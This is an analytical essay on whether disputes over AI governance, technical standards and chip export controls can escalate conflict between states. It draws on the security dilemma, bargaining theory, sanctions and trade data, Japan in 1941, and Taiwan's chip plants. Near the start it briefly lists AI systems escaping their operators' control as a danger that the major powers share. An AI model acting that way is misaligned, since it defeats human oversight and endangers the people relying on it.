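# Can disagreement over AI rules itself escalate conflict between states?

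## The disputed rules and the meaning of escalation

Governments disagree about who should write the rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which technical standards should prevail, and which chips, models and services may cross borders. The most prominent disputes are between the United States and China, though the European Union, India and many smaller states also have their own positions. In these rule disputes, governments disagree over a text, a specification or a licence rather than territory or military forces. Political scientists have long studied how disputes lead to war, but they have mostly considered disputes over land and armies. Whether rule disputes can also lead to war is a less familiar question.

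Governments share some concerns about AI but regulate it differently. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security institute, lists four dangers that worry all the major powers: AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing before release and rejects compulsory licensing, while the EU's AI Act puts binding obligations on the most capable general-purpose models.

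### Three kinds of rule dispute

Some disputes concern governance proposals, meaning plans for who decides about AI and through which institutions. In July 2026, for example, 29 countries including China, Russia and Indonesia signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). (Two months earlier Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, had already described Chinese diplomacy on the subject as an offensive.)

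Other disputed rules are technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes seven Chinese national standards from June for how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, identify themselves, find one another and call on outside tools. National standards can lead to disputes when foreign systems do not fit them, or when two governments each want their own version to be the world's. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the co-chair of a United Nations telecommunications agency's initiative on identity for AI agents went to a conference in Wuzhen in November wanting to know how Chinese agents could work with systems from elsewhere.

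The remaining kind is the export control, a law that forbids the transfer of goods, technology or services abroad, or requires a licence for it. The current example is the American rule of November 2026 against remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, which the Commerce Department announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule is also extraterritorial, since it regulates conduct outside the United States.

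These measures affect the other side quite differently. An unwelcome proposal does a government no immediate harm, while a rival standard costs its firms money if they have to build two versions of their products. An export control restricts access to goods or technology at once.

### The escalation ladder

To escalate, in what follows, is to move up a ladder of five steps.

1. Protest. A government objects in words. Before the First World War Britain objected to Germany's new battle fleet, on the ground that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at the British, as the American political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).
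2. Economic retaliation. A government cuts trade or raises its price in answer to something the other side has done. The United States did this with its oil embargo on Japan in 1941.
3. Coercion of people or firms. A government turns its power on particular companies or individuals from the other side. Shortly before the Wuzhen conference the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems and to stop buying them. That is a mild case, because the order binds only the government's own agencies. Jailing a foreign executive would be a severe one.
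4. Militarized dispute. One state threatens, displays or uses military force against another, short of war. The American and British air strikes on Iraq in the years before the 2003 invasion belong on this step.
5. War. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor came four months after the oil embargo.

Placing export controls on this ladder takes some care. A control that a government adopts for its own reasons is the matter in dispute, but one that it adopts to punish the other side's control is already the second step. Governments rarely admit to retaliating, so a measure's place on the ladder often has to be judged from its timing and wording.

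The militarized dispute has the tightest definition of the five steps because scholars count such disputes. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a dataset covering 1816 to 2014, includes an episode only if one state explicitly directs a threat, display or use of force at another's government, officials, forces, property or territory. Threatening a blockade, putting forces on alert, seizing something by force and exchanging fire all count. Even a ruinous export ban does not count unless a state also threatens, displays or uses force. The standard data on conflict therefore omit the lower three steps, where most rule disputes happen, and end too early to include any of the AI disputes above.

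The ladder ranks events by severity but does not predict that one step leads to the next. States skip steps, move back down, or stay on a low step for decades.

### Why states that would rather not fight sometimes do

Most governments do not want a war with a strong rival, yet such wars happen. Three of the explanations in the literature recur in arguments about AI.

The best-known mechanism is the security dilemma. Jervis defines it by the fact that many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, a family might buy a very heavy car for protection on the road. In a collision they will do better and the people in a small car will do worse, so the neighbours buy heavy cars too, and in the end everyone has paid more and nobody is much safer. Jervis contrasts the dilemma with window bars, which protect a home without threatening anyone but burglars. States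 have few protections of that kind. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that could also raid German ports and cut off German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

The security dilemma is less severe for a state that can survive misplaced trust, because it has time to find out what the other side intends. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it watched every disturbance and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

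James Fearon, who uses bargaining theory to study the causes of war, doubts that the dilemma explains any war by itself. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that fighting costs both sides something. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, less 10). Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40, such as 50 and 50 or 58 and 42. Frightened states have the same reason to look for such a deal as calm ones do. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what stops states from finding a deal or keeping it.

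Fearon has two main answers. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. The other is the commitment problem. (He also considers issues that cannot be divided, which might seem to fit technical standards, since a plug has one shape or another. But he finds this less convincing, because states can usually make up a loss on one issue with a gain on a different one.)

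The commitment problem can arise when a bakery hires a trainee. A young man offers to work for low wages in return for training, and promises never to open a shop across the street. Both he and the baker would gain from the deal, but no court will enforce the promise. Once he can bake, he will have good reason to break it, so the baker turns him away even though he is sincere when he makes it.

The problem arises between states when one is rising and the other declining. The rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the declining state may prefer fighting now to bargaining later from weakness. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears a future attack less than the peace it will have to accept once the other has grown stronger. This can happen even when neither state misunderstands the other. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and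 in Fearon's view this made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war on its own.

Conflict can also escalate through misperception, when one side mistakes a harmless act for hostility and responds in kind, and the other, not knowing why, turns hostile as well. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses the word broadly, to include wrong inferences, wrong estimates of consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react. He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, the American secretary of state Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would enter the Korean War as American troops approached its border. When China did enter, American leaders were sure it had had no cause for alarm and attributed the intervention to sheer hostility.

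States also make the opposite error. In the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Some misjudgments have a sensible basis. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon observes that the warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight.

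### What "itself" means

The claim that a rule dispute can itself escalate a conflict has at least three readings. The dispute may be an independent cause, leading to a crisis between two states that have few other disagreements. It may be an accelerant, making an existing rivalry worse or bringing a crisis on sooner. Or it may be a symptom of a rivalry that also produces other disputes, in which case settling the rules would change little.

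Historians have had this argument about older conflicts. Jervis describes a debate over the Seven Years' War, which began with small clashes between Britain and France in North America. Patrice Higonnet argues that nobody wanted the war, and that the two governments escalated a trivial dispute by responding to each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replies that mastery of North America was at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small only because each side thought it could win easily. Both accounts describe the same sequence of events. Jervis's view of the United States and Japan in the 1930s is similar to Blainey's. He argues that their threats and embargoes mostly revealed that their aims were incompatible, rather than making them so. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin remembers being stunned to find him arguing, similarly, that the security dilemma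 had not caused the Cold War.

Jervis points out that merely contesting an issue raises its stakes, because reputation and influence become involved, and that a government that has staked its prestige on a position finds it harder to back down than it would have at the start. A dispute over something minor, such as a numbering scheme for AI agents, could therefore come to matter to two rivals far more than the numbering itself.

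To distinguish between the readings, it would help to know whether the crisis would have happened without the dispute, whether the dispute came before the hostility, and whether friendly states with equally sharp disputes stay at peace. Each reading implies a different set of answers.

| Role of the rule dispute | Crisis without the dispute? | Which came first? | Friendly states with equally sharp disputes |
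|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cause | No | The dispute | Some of them climb the ladder too |
| Accelerant | Perhaps, but later or milder | The hostility, which grows faster once the dispute starts | They stay near the bottom |
| Symptom | Yes, much the same | The hostility, with the dispute rising and falling alongside it | They stay near the bottom |

Rule disputes between friendly states can show that such a dispute is not enough to cause a crisis. They can't show whether a dispute speeds up a rivalry or only reflects one, since friendly states would stay at peace in either case. The best way to find out is to ask what would have happened without the dispute, but Jervis warns that such questions "do not permit conclusive answers". Some are easier to answer than others. He is confident that a better understanding of Hitler would not have prevented war in Europe, but much less sure about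 1914. Records of what leaders thought they were fighting over help, as do cases in which two rivals settled a dispute and the hostility either eased or continued.

Timing can be a misleading test, though it looks like the easiest one. If Blainey is right, the clash of aims over North America began before the fighting there, so anyone who dated the hostility from the first shots would have mistaken a symptom for a cause. The date that matters is when the two sides' aims came into conflict, which is usually harder to find than the date of a law or a protest.

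Comparing China with friendly states is difficult because their disputes with the United States may not be "equally sharp". Friendly states do have plenty to disagree about. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report on the November chip rule, mentions Senate bills that would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries that are not in the group of American adversaries, including Singapore and Brazil. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American parent companies, while China faces a ban on the most advanced chips. If Singapore reacts more calmly to its licence requirements than China does to its ban, the reason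 may be friendship or the lighter restriction. Evidence for the comparison is also limited because, as Jervis complains, scholars are drawn to conflict and have neglected states that get along.

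## How often economic disputes have turned into armed ones

Political scientists and economists have compiled large datasets on sanctions, tariffs and trade agreements, which they usually compare with counts of militarized disputes. Each observation is usually one pair of states in one year. Researchers typically ask whether two states are more likely to have a militarized dispute the year after one sanctions the other.

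### Sanctions and force

In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) found in data for 1948 to 1998 that military force became significantly more likely after a sanction, even though governments often choose sanctions in the hope of avoiding force. Democracies were especially likely to end up in a militarized dispute after imposing one. They think this is because democratic leaders face conflicting pressures. A leader who publicly sanctions another country will look weak to voters if he backs down, but voters and firms also want the sanctions to cost them as little as possible. The target takes the low cost as a sign that the sanctioning government isn't serious and holds out, even though that government can no longer easily back down.

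In a doctoral dissertation, *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) examined 639 sanctions imposed between 1971 and 2000. In 183 cases (29%), the state that imposed the sanction started a militarized dispute with its target within a year. That is a high rate, given how rare such disputes are. But 80% of the 915 militarized disputes in the sample occurred without a sanction in the year before. A dispute followed 47% of sanctions in 1971–1989 but only 21% in 1990–2000, when governments imposed sanctions about four times as often.

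Venteicher then compared pairs of states with and without sanctions, controlling for distance, military power, alliances, trade and democracy. In the 1990s, the odds of a dispute were about 30% higher for pairs with a sanction. The same kind of model showed no clear effect in the earlier period. When the United States imposed the sanction, the odds were nearly four times as high in the earlier period and nearly three times as high in the 1990s.

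Morgan and Schwebach (1997), cited by Venteicher, found that sanctions were associated with slightly less conflict, though the result could have been due to chance. A large gap in military power between the two states reduced conflict much more reliably.

### The selection problem

Sanctions and fighting may be correlated only because hostile states do both. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq that month, and a coalition went to war with it in January 1991. A dataset would record a sanction followed by a war, but the invasion was the reason for both.

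The invented figures below show how large the illusion can be. Suppose 200 pairs of states are hostile, 1,000 are friendly, and sanctions have no effect on whether a pair fights.

| | Pairs with a sanction | Disputes among them | Pairs without a sanction | Disputes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Friendly | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| All | 200 | 21 (10.5%) | 1,000 | 29 (2.9%) |

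Hostile pairs fight exactly as often with a sanction as without one, and the same is true of friendly pairs. But a researcher who couldn't tell hostile pairs from friendly ones would see only the bottom row and conclude that sanctions more than triple the risk. The risk looks higher because hostile pairs make up half of the sanctioned pairs and only a tenth of the others.

Governments usually prefer to threaten a sanction before imposing it, and a target that doesn't care much about the issue will give in to the threat. The sanctions that governments actually impose therefore fall mostly on stubborn targets, with whom an armed dispute was more likely even without sanctions.

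Lektzian and Sprecher use a Heckman selection model, among other methods. The model has one equation for how cases enter the sample and another for their outcomes, and it allows hidden factors to influence both. It works well only if the researcher can find something that affects entry into the sample but not the outcome, which is hard to find for sanctions and war. Venteicher decided against this method because many sanctions come without a threat and many disputes without a sanction. The dissertation relies instead on control variables, the time since a pair of states last had a dispute, and the order of events. None of these would account for a quarrel that began shortly before the sanction.

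Venteicher has some evidence on what might drive both sanctions and militarized disputes. For sanctions that followed a threat, the data record how committed the government was to the issue. Strongly committed governments went on to start 46 militarized disputes and moderately committed ones 27. Weakly committed governments started none, although they had imposed at least 29 sanctions. Venteicher infers that a government that cares enough about an issue will keep moving to harsher tools until it gets its way. If so, the sanction is mostly a sign of how much the government cares, and removing it would not make the dispute much safer.

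*Sanctioning violence*, an article on third-party economic coercion, argues that sanctions also make a country more likely to be attacked by states that had no part in them, because they make other states less reluctant to use force against it. Hostility between the sanctioning state and its target can't explain this added risk, but a government with many enemies might attract both sanctions and attacks.

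### Trade, tariffs and trade blocs

Most studies of trade and conflict test whether states that trade more with each other fight less. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, examined pairs of states from 1870 to 1938, using 14,341 yearly observations that included 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate dependence was associated with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence was associated with more. Barbieri controlled for shared borders, democracy, military capabilities and alliances, which removes some of the selection problem, but hostility that these variables don't capture could still affect the results. The study found no effect on wars, though 14 wars are too few to rule one out.

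Trade barriers may affect the risk of war more than the amount of trade does. McDonald (2004), in *Peace through Trade or Free Trade?*, found in statistical tests that freer trade reduced military conflict, while a larger volume of trade alone did not. The paper's explanation is that protection enriches domestic groups that are likely to support war, weakens the exporters who would oppose it, and wins the government political support that it can use to build up its forces. McDonald thinks this can explain why the First World War broke out between close trading partners. However, the same groups could be behind both the tariffs and the aggressive foreign policy, and then cutting the tariffs would not remove the cause of conflict.

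Trade agreements seem to bring peace mainly to their members. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2000), in *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict*, argue that states in the same preferential agreement, which gives members easier access to each other's markets, are less prone to militarized disputes than other states, though states that already get along are also more likely to sign one. Agreements may make conflict with outsiders more likely. *Insiders versus Outsiders* estimates how much each agreement cut the exports of non-members between 1961 and 2000. It finds more militarized disputes between members and non-members where those losses were larger. *Regionalism and conflict* (2016) reaches a similar result with a theoretical model.

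The best recent attempt to avoid the selection problem is *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (2026), in which Feng, Huang and colleagues studied pairs of states from 1962 to 2014, when air freight became much cheaper. This helped some pairs far more than others. Goods travel 14,000 kilometres by sea from Lithuania to Iraq but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route. Jet freighters improved for reasons unrelated to relations between Lithuania and Iraq, so the extra trade they caused can show how trade affects conflict. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), an article that one of the economists co-wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubling a pair's trade cut its probability of militarized conflict by about 30%. Using the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between Europe and East Asia, produced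 the same result. One possible weakness is that cheaper flights also carry tourists, migrants and diplomats, so trade may not explain the whole reduction.

*Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) found a smaller effect with a different method. Ito compared each pair of states with itself over time, which removes permanent differences such as distance or an old enmity, but not a new quarrel that both raises the risk of conflict and reduces trade. The data cover 1976 to 2014 and contain 1,178 disputes in 267,344 observations, an average risk of about 0.44%. For two democracies, doubling trade was associated with a fall in risk of about 0.05 percentage points, roughly a tenth of that average. The effect was weak or absent when one of the states was authoritarian. This is hard to reconcile with the CSIS article, which puts China and Myanmar among the countries where trade reduced the risk most.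 Ito also tried to reuse an earlier study's method for isolating the effect of trade, but dropped it after correcting impossible values in one of its variables and finding that the method no longer worked.

Economists have also begun to model tariffs and war together. In *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025), two rivals bargain over a dispute, and each hides how much a war would cost it. The chance of a peaceful settlement is the square of their combined cost of war divided by the square of a number measuring how uncertain the bargaining is, up to a maximum of 1. With a combined cost of 9 and an uncertainty of 10, the chance of peace is 81%. If tariffs reduce trade and lower the combined cost to 8, it falls to 64%. A state that depends less on a rival would suffer less in a war, so it has less reason to make concessions to prevent one.

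The estimated effect for the United States and China is small. In the VoxTalk podcast *The Safety Paradox*, Méjean says a 20-point rise in American tariffs, about as much as in Donald Trump's first term, raises the probability of war by 2%. The model takes the underlying dispute as given, so it can't show whether a quarrel over tariffs or rules would start such a dispute.

*Can sanctions deter wars?* (2026), by the same three economists, applies the model to Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia, which in the model raised the probability of full-scale war by more than five percentage points. In this case the hostility plainly came before the cut in trade. The economists also estimate that the sanctions in force by 2024 could have deterred the 2022 invasion if other countries had credibly threatened them in 2021. That result doesn't contradict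 Lektzian and Sprecher, because the threat of sanctions gives a country a reason to avoid war, and it has less to lose once they are imposed.

### Trade wars without shooting

In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) argues that American policymakers are wrong to believe that aggressive economic competition with China won't lead to armed conflict. Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that the designers of the post-war trading system limited such competition to preserve peace, and that disregard for those limits is now raising the risk of war.

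Several bitter trade disputes have ended without fighting. In the 1980s the United States and Japan quarrelled over cars, steel and semiconductors. Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports, and in 1987 the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics, saying that Japan had broken an agreement on semiconductors. The dispute went no higher than economic retaliation, the second step of the ladder. But Japan was an ally that hosted American troops and relied on them for its defence, so this was a sharp dispute between friendly states.

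The tariff war between the United States and China is a harder case to judge. In July 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China responded the same day. By late 2019 the tariffs covered most of the trade between the two countries, and in January 2020 they signed a partial agreement. Nobody fired a shot, but on 30 September 2018, six days after new American tariffs on another $200 billion of goods took effect, a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS Decatur near a reef in the South China Sea. The dispute over those waters was much older than the tariffs, but a researcher who simply counted the military incidents that followed tariffs might well include this one.

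Trade wars that stay peaceful are weak evidence against Kulacki's view, because militarized disputes are rare. If a trade war nearly tripled the risk of one, as American sanctions did in Venteicher's data for the 1990s, then starting from Ito's average risk of 0.44% a year, a ten-year trade war would still have about an 88% chance of passing without a militarized dispute. The starting risk for the United States and China is much higher than average, so their peaceful tariff war is somewhat stronger evidence. It shows that a large trade war between rivals need not lead to fighting, but it can't show that such a trade war adds no risk.

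### From tariffs to AI rules

Little of this evidence applies to arguments over governance proposals, which don't stop any goods from crossing a border. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, measured how different kinds of hostility affect trade. Everyday diplomatic friction made up most of the hostility they recorded and had no effect on trade. Hostility over trade itself did reduce trade, and retaliation made the losses grow over several months. So a quarrel about which body should govern AI is unlikely to raise the risk of war by reducing trade, unless it leads to tariffs or bans.

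Rival technical standards look more like trade blocs. If a group of countries adopted a common standard for AI agents and this reduced outsiders' exports, the findings on non-members of trade agreements would be a reasonable guide to the risk of conflict, though those agreements usually cover far more of the economy than AI products make up.

Export controls resemble sanctions, but a sanction normally comes with a demand. Lektzian and Sprecher's explanation depends on a leader who can't be seen to drop that demand. The American chip restrictions are meant mainly to deny China a capability, so there may be no concession that would end them. The retaliatory controls of 2025 and 2026 are closer to ordinary sanctions.

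The trade studies, which look at total trade between two countries, also suggest only a small effect. If doubling trade cuts the risk of conflict by 30%, and losing trade raises the risk at the same rate, then a chip ban that reduced trade between two countries by 5% would raise their risk by about 3%. But this calculation treats all goods alike. A country that loses a product it cannot replace, as Japan did with American oil in 1941, can feel far more threatened than the fall in its total trade would suggest.

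## Export denial and the fear of falling behind

An export ban can keep weakening its target for years. A country that can't buy the best machine tools, jet engines or computer chips may be nearly as strong as its rival now but much weaker in ten years. Leaders who expect that decline have a reason to fight while they still have a fair chance of winning. They are like the declining state in Fearon's commitment problem, except that the rival government is causing the decline with its own laws.

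### When fighting now pays

Suppose two states dispute something that yields benefits every year and can be shared, such as influence in a region. Its total value is 1, and a war would permanently decide who gets it. One of the states is about to weaken. It would win a war this year with probability p, but a war in any later year with a lower probability q. War would cause it losses of c, on the same scale. It gives this year a weight of 1 − d and all later years a combined weight of d.

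Fighting now is worth p − c. To keep the peace this year, the most the rival can offer is the entire prize for the year, which is worth 1 − d. From next year the rival is stronger and has no reason to offer more than the weakened state could get by fighting then, which is q − c. Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − d) + d(q − c), and fighting now pays if

(p − c) > (1 − d) + d(q − c)

If a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war this year (p), would lose 0.1 by fighting (c), and discounts each later year by a factor of 0.9 (d), war this year is worth 0.5 to it. Peace is worth at most 0.01 + 0.9q, where q is its chance of winning if it waits a year. War is therefore the better choice once q falls below about 0.54, a drop of less than six points. The rival can't prevent this war by offering a bigger share of the later years, because the promise wouldn't be credible.

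Rearranging the condition gives the smallest fall in strength that makes war pay:

p − q > (1 − p + c) × (1 − d)/d

A strong state will go to war over a smaller fall in its chance of winning than a weak state will. With the same c and d, a state that would win today with probability 0.9 will fight over a loss of just over two percentage points, while one that starts at 0.3 will fight only over a loss of almost nine. The speed of the fall also matters, because the state compares its chances from one year to the next. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 within a year makes war the better choice. The same fall spread over five years, at 0.04 a year, never makes war the better choice, because each year the rival can make up for the small loss with a larger share.

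Now raise the cost of war to c = 0.55. Fighting this year is worth only 0.05, while having the whole prize for a single year is worth 0.1, so peace is better even if the weakening state gets nothing afterwards. No fall in q can make war pay. (The formula needs a floor here. Once q is below c, the term q − c is negative, but a state that would lose by fighting can simply decline to fight and end up with nothing, so that term can't go below zero.)

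With these values of p and d, the line lies at c = 0.5. Below it, the cost of war makes little difference. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.4 only moves the threshold for q from 0.54 to 0.51, because a costlier war also weakens the state's position in later bargaining. Above the line, the state in the model has no reason to start a preventive war. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than half of what they were fighting over, which would put it above the line.

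A government can repeal an export ban, whereas Russia could hardly have stopped its economy growing to reassure Germany in 1914. That ought to make this version of the commitment problem easier to solve, although the government can later reimpose the ban. The target would be more secure with things that no later order can take away, such as a stockpile or the ability to make the goods itself, but those are what the other government wants to deny it.

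### Why expected trade can matter more than current trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory of war around this fear. Liberals hold that trade keeps the peace because war would destroy that trade. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, reply that dependence is a weakness, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. According to Snyder's summary of Copeland's theory in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), the effect of trade depends on what states expect from it in the future and whether they think dependence will benefit them or leave them vulnerable.

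Suppose a country gains 10 a year from trade with a rival and would lose 20 a year if the rival cut it off, because it has closed the factories and mines it would then need. If it thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, the relationship is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the relationship is worth −5. Current trade is the same in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at that would consider them equally peaceful.

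In a Chinese-language review of Copeland's book, Hu (2021), a doctoral student at Peking University, describes its theory as combining the study of trade with the study of preventive war. The theory assumes that states want security above welfare, social cohesion or glory. Hu also highlights what Copeland calls the trade-security dilemma, in which a government restricts trade because it fears a rival's growth. The rival then becomes more pessimistic about trade and takes a harder line to protect its supplies, which seems to justify the restrictions.

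The theory's weak point is its reliance on leaders' expectations. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Copeland does not trace these expectations to objective features of the international system. If nothing outside leaders' minds determines what they expect, the theory can't forecast much. Researchers can also easily find pessimistic memos in the archives of a state that went to war, and they search less thoroughly in the archives of states that didn't.

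### Japan in 1941

Japan seems to be the best-fitting case. In the late 1930s it bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. It had been at war in China since 1937, and in late July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japan now needed a licence to pay for anything, and although the order did not mention oil, American officials never released the money for it. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also froze Japanese assets.

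Within days the head of Japan's naval staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that the oil reserves would last about two years, or a year and a half if there was fighting. He was not confident that Japan could win. On 6 September the government resolved to prepare for war with the United States while continuing to negotiate, and on 1 December it decided to fight.

In the model's terms, Japan had a low p and expected q to fall close to zero, since its fleet couldn't sail without fuel. At p = 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, war is the better choice once q drops below 0.21. That cost is low given what the war did to Japan, but its leaders acted on what they expected at the time. They could also hope to replace the lost oil by capturing the Dutch oilfields. Copeland's theory explains the timing well, since Japan kept receiving oil until July and then lost the prospect of getting more.

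The rival reading is that Japanese expansion caused the embargo. The United States banned scrap iron exports to Japan in September 1940, days after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, and the asset freeze also followed the move south. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, a conference in the emperor's presence approved a southern advance and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan could have regained trade peacefully by withdrawing from China and Indochina, but its leaders refused. This supports Jervis's view that the two countries' aims were already incompatible.

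A defender of Copeland can argue that Japan's poor trade expectations came before its expansion as well as after it. In the early 1930s the United States and the British Empire raised tariffs on foreign goods, and many Japanese officers and officials concluded that a country without its own raw materials needed an empire. But other countries also lost markets in the Depression and did not invade their neighbours, so closed markets can't be the whole explanation.

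The embargo seems mainly to have hastened the war. The conference of 2 July shows that a conflict was coming anyway, and Nagano's estimate helps explain why Japan attacked in December 1941 instead of waiting another year or two. An embargo on a friendly country with no army abroad would have been very different.

### AI chips and Taiwan

Today the argument concerns Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own and where TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, American export controls have kept the best of those chips out of China. Writers disagree about whether these controls raise or lower the risk of war.

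One argument is that export controls leave Beijing with less to lose from attacking Taiwan. Destroying or blockading Taiwan's chip plants would hurt every country that depends on them, and many people have seen this as helping to protect the island. A country that can't buy the plants' best chips loses less when production stops. The model of tariffs and war by Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig has the same logic.

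In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that Beijing might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered if it believed that American companies using Taiwanese chips were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. An attack could hold those companies back by stopping production at the chip plants, even without capturing them.

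The cost argument is sound, but the effect it describes is probably small. The controls cover the most advanced AI chips, and Chinese manufacturers still depend on Taiwan for many others. In the model, a change in the cost of war matters only if it moves the total across the threshold above which war never pays. The largest cost of invading Taiwan would come from fighting the United States, and if Beijing expected that fight, losing access to some chips would add little to the total. The chips would matter more if Beijing expected Washington to stay out.

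The opposing argument is that export controls preserve a lead that deters attack. Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument, although he is sceptical that AGI will transform warfare between nuclear states. He thinks that if a state that wants to change borders got better targeting first, it could more easily seize territory in some circumstances. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If controls delay China's access to such targeting, they keep its chance of winning low.

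Both arguments could be right under this model. A large American lead deters a rival from war by lowering p, but a growing lead gives the rival a reason to fight now by making q lower still. If p and q are equal, war is never the better choice, however weak the state is. So a steady lead is safe in this respect, but a widening one may not be. With the original values of c and d, a state with a 40% chance of winning now would prefer war to waiting if it expected a 30% chance next year. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) includes a similar condition in its argument that a state racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, runs a serious risk of great-power war unless its rivals don't grasp what is at stake, can't see what it is doing, or believe that they can still win. An export control that did everything its supporters hoped for would end the rivals' belief that they can still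 win.

Beijing's expectations therefore matter more than its current chip shortage, and the signs are mixed. Triolo points to the strong models that China's DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls, and to Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had all the computing power it wanted, which implies that the controls were working. The rules have also been hard to predict. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to satisfy American limits on sales to China, but Washington stopped its export in April 2025, then relented within months. A Chinese buyer would learn from this not to count on being allowed to buy the same chips next year.

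War is still less attractive for China than it was for Japan. Japan was using up its oil reserves and could foresee when it would be helpless. Chips already installed keep working for years, and a country can learn to make better ones, so waiting may improve China's position. Japan could pump oil from a captured well, but a captured chip plant would soon stop without foreign machines, spare parts and engineers. So far China has answered American controls with its own controls, mainly on minerals, and these belong on the second step of the ladder.

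### RAND on preventive attack

The most direct study of the question comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the approach of AGI could tempt a state to attack, either to stop a rival from getting it or to keep the advantage for itself. After working through three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than war to prevent a monopoly. The same finding appears in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

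This judgment depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. They are the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes being subject to a stronger rival's demands. The first three variables correspond roughly to q, p and c. The fourth explains why the United States never considered attacking Britain while Britain was building nuclear weapons, although British power was growing too.

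The model suggests that a state with a monopoly is more tempted to attack than the state that is behind. Because the state with the monopoly is stronger, even a small expected loss from not fighting can make an attack worthwhile. The state that is behind has worse odds, so it would need to expect a much larger loss. If the United States got to AGI first, the greater danger on RAND's analysis would be an American attack to stop China catching up. Export controls let a leader protect its lead with much smaller losses than a war, and by reducing the American incentive to attack, they may offset some of the fear they create in Beijing.

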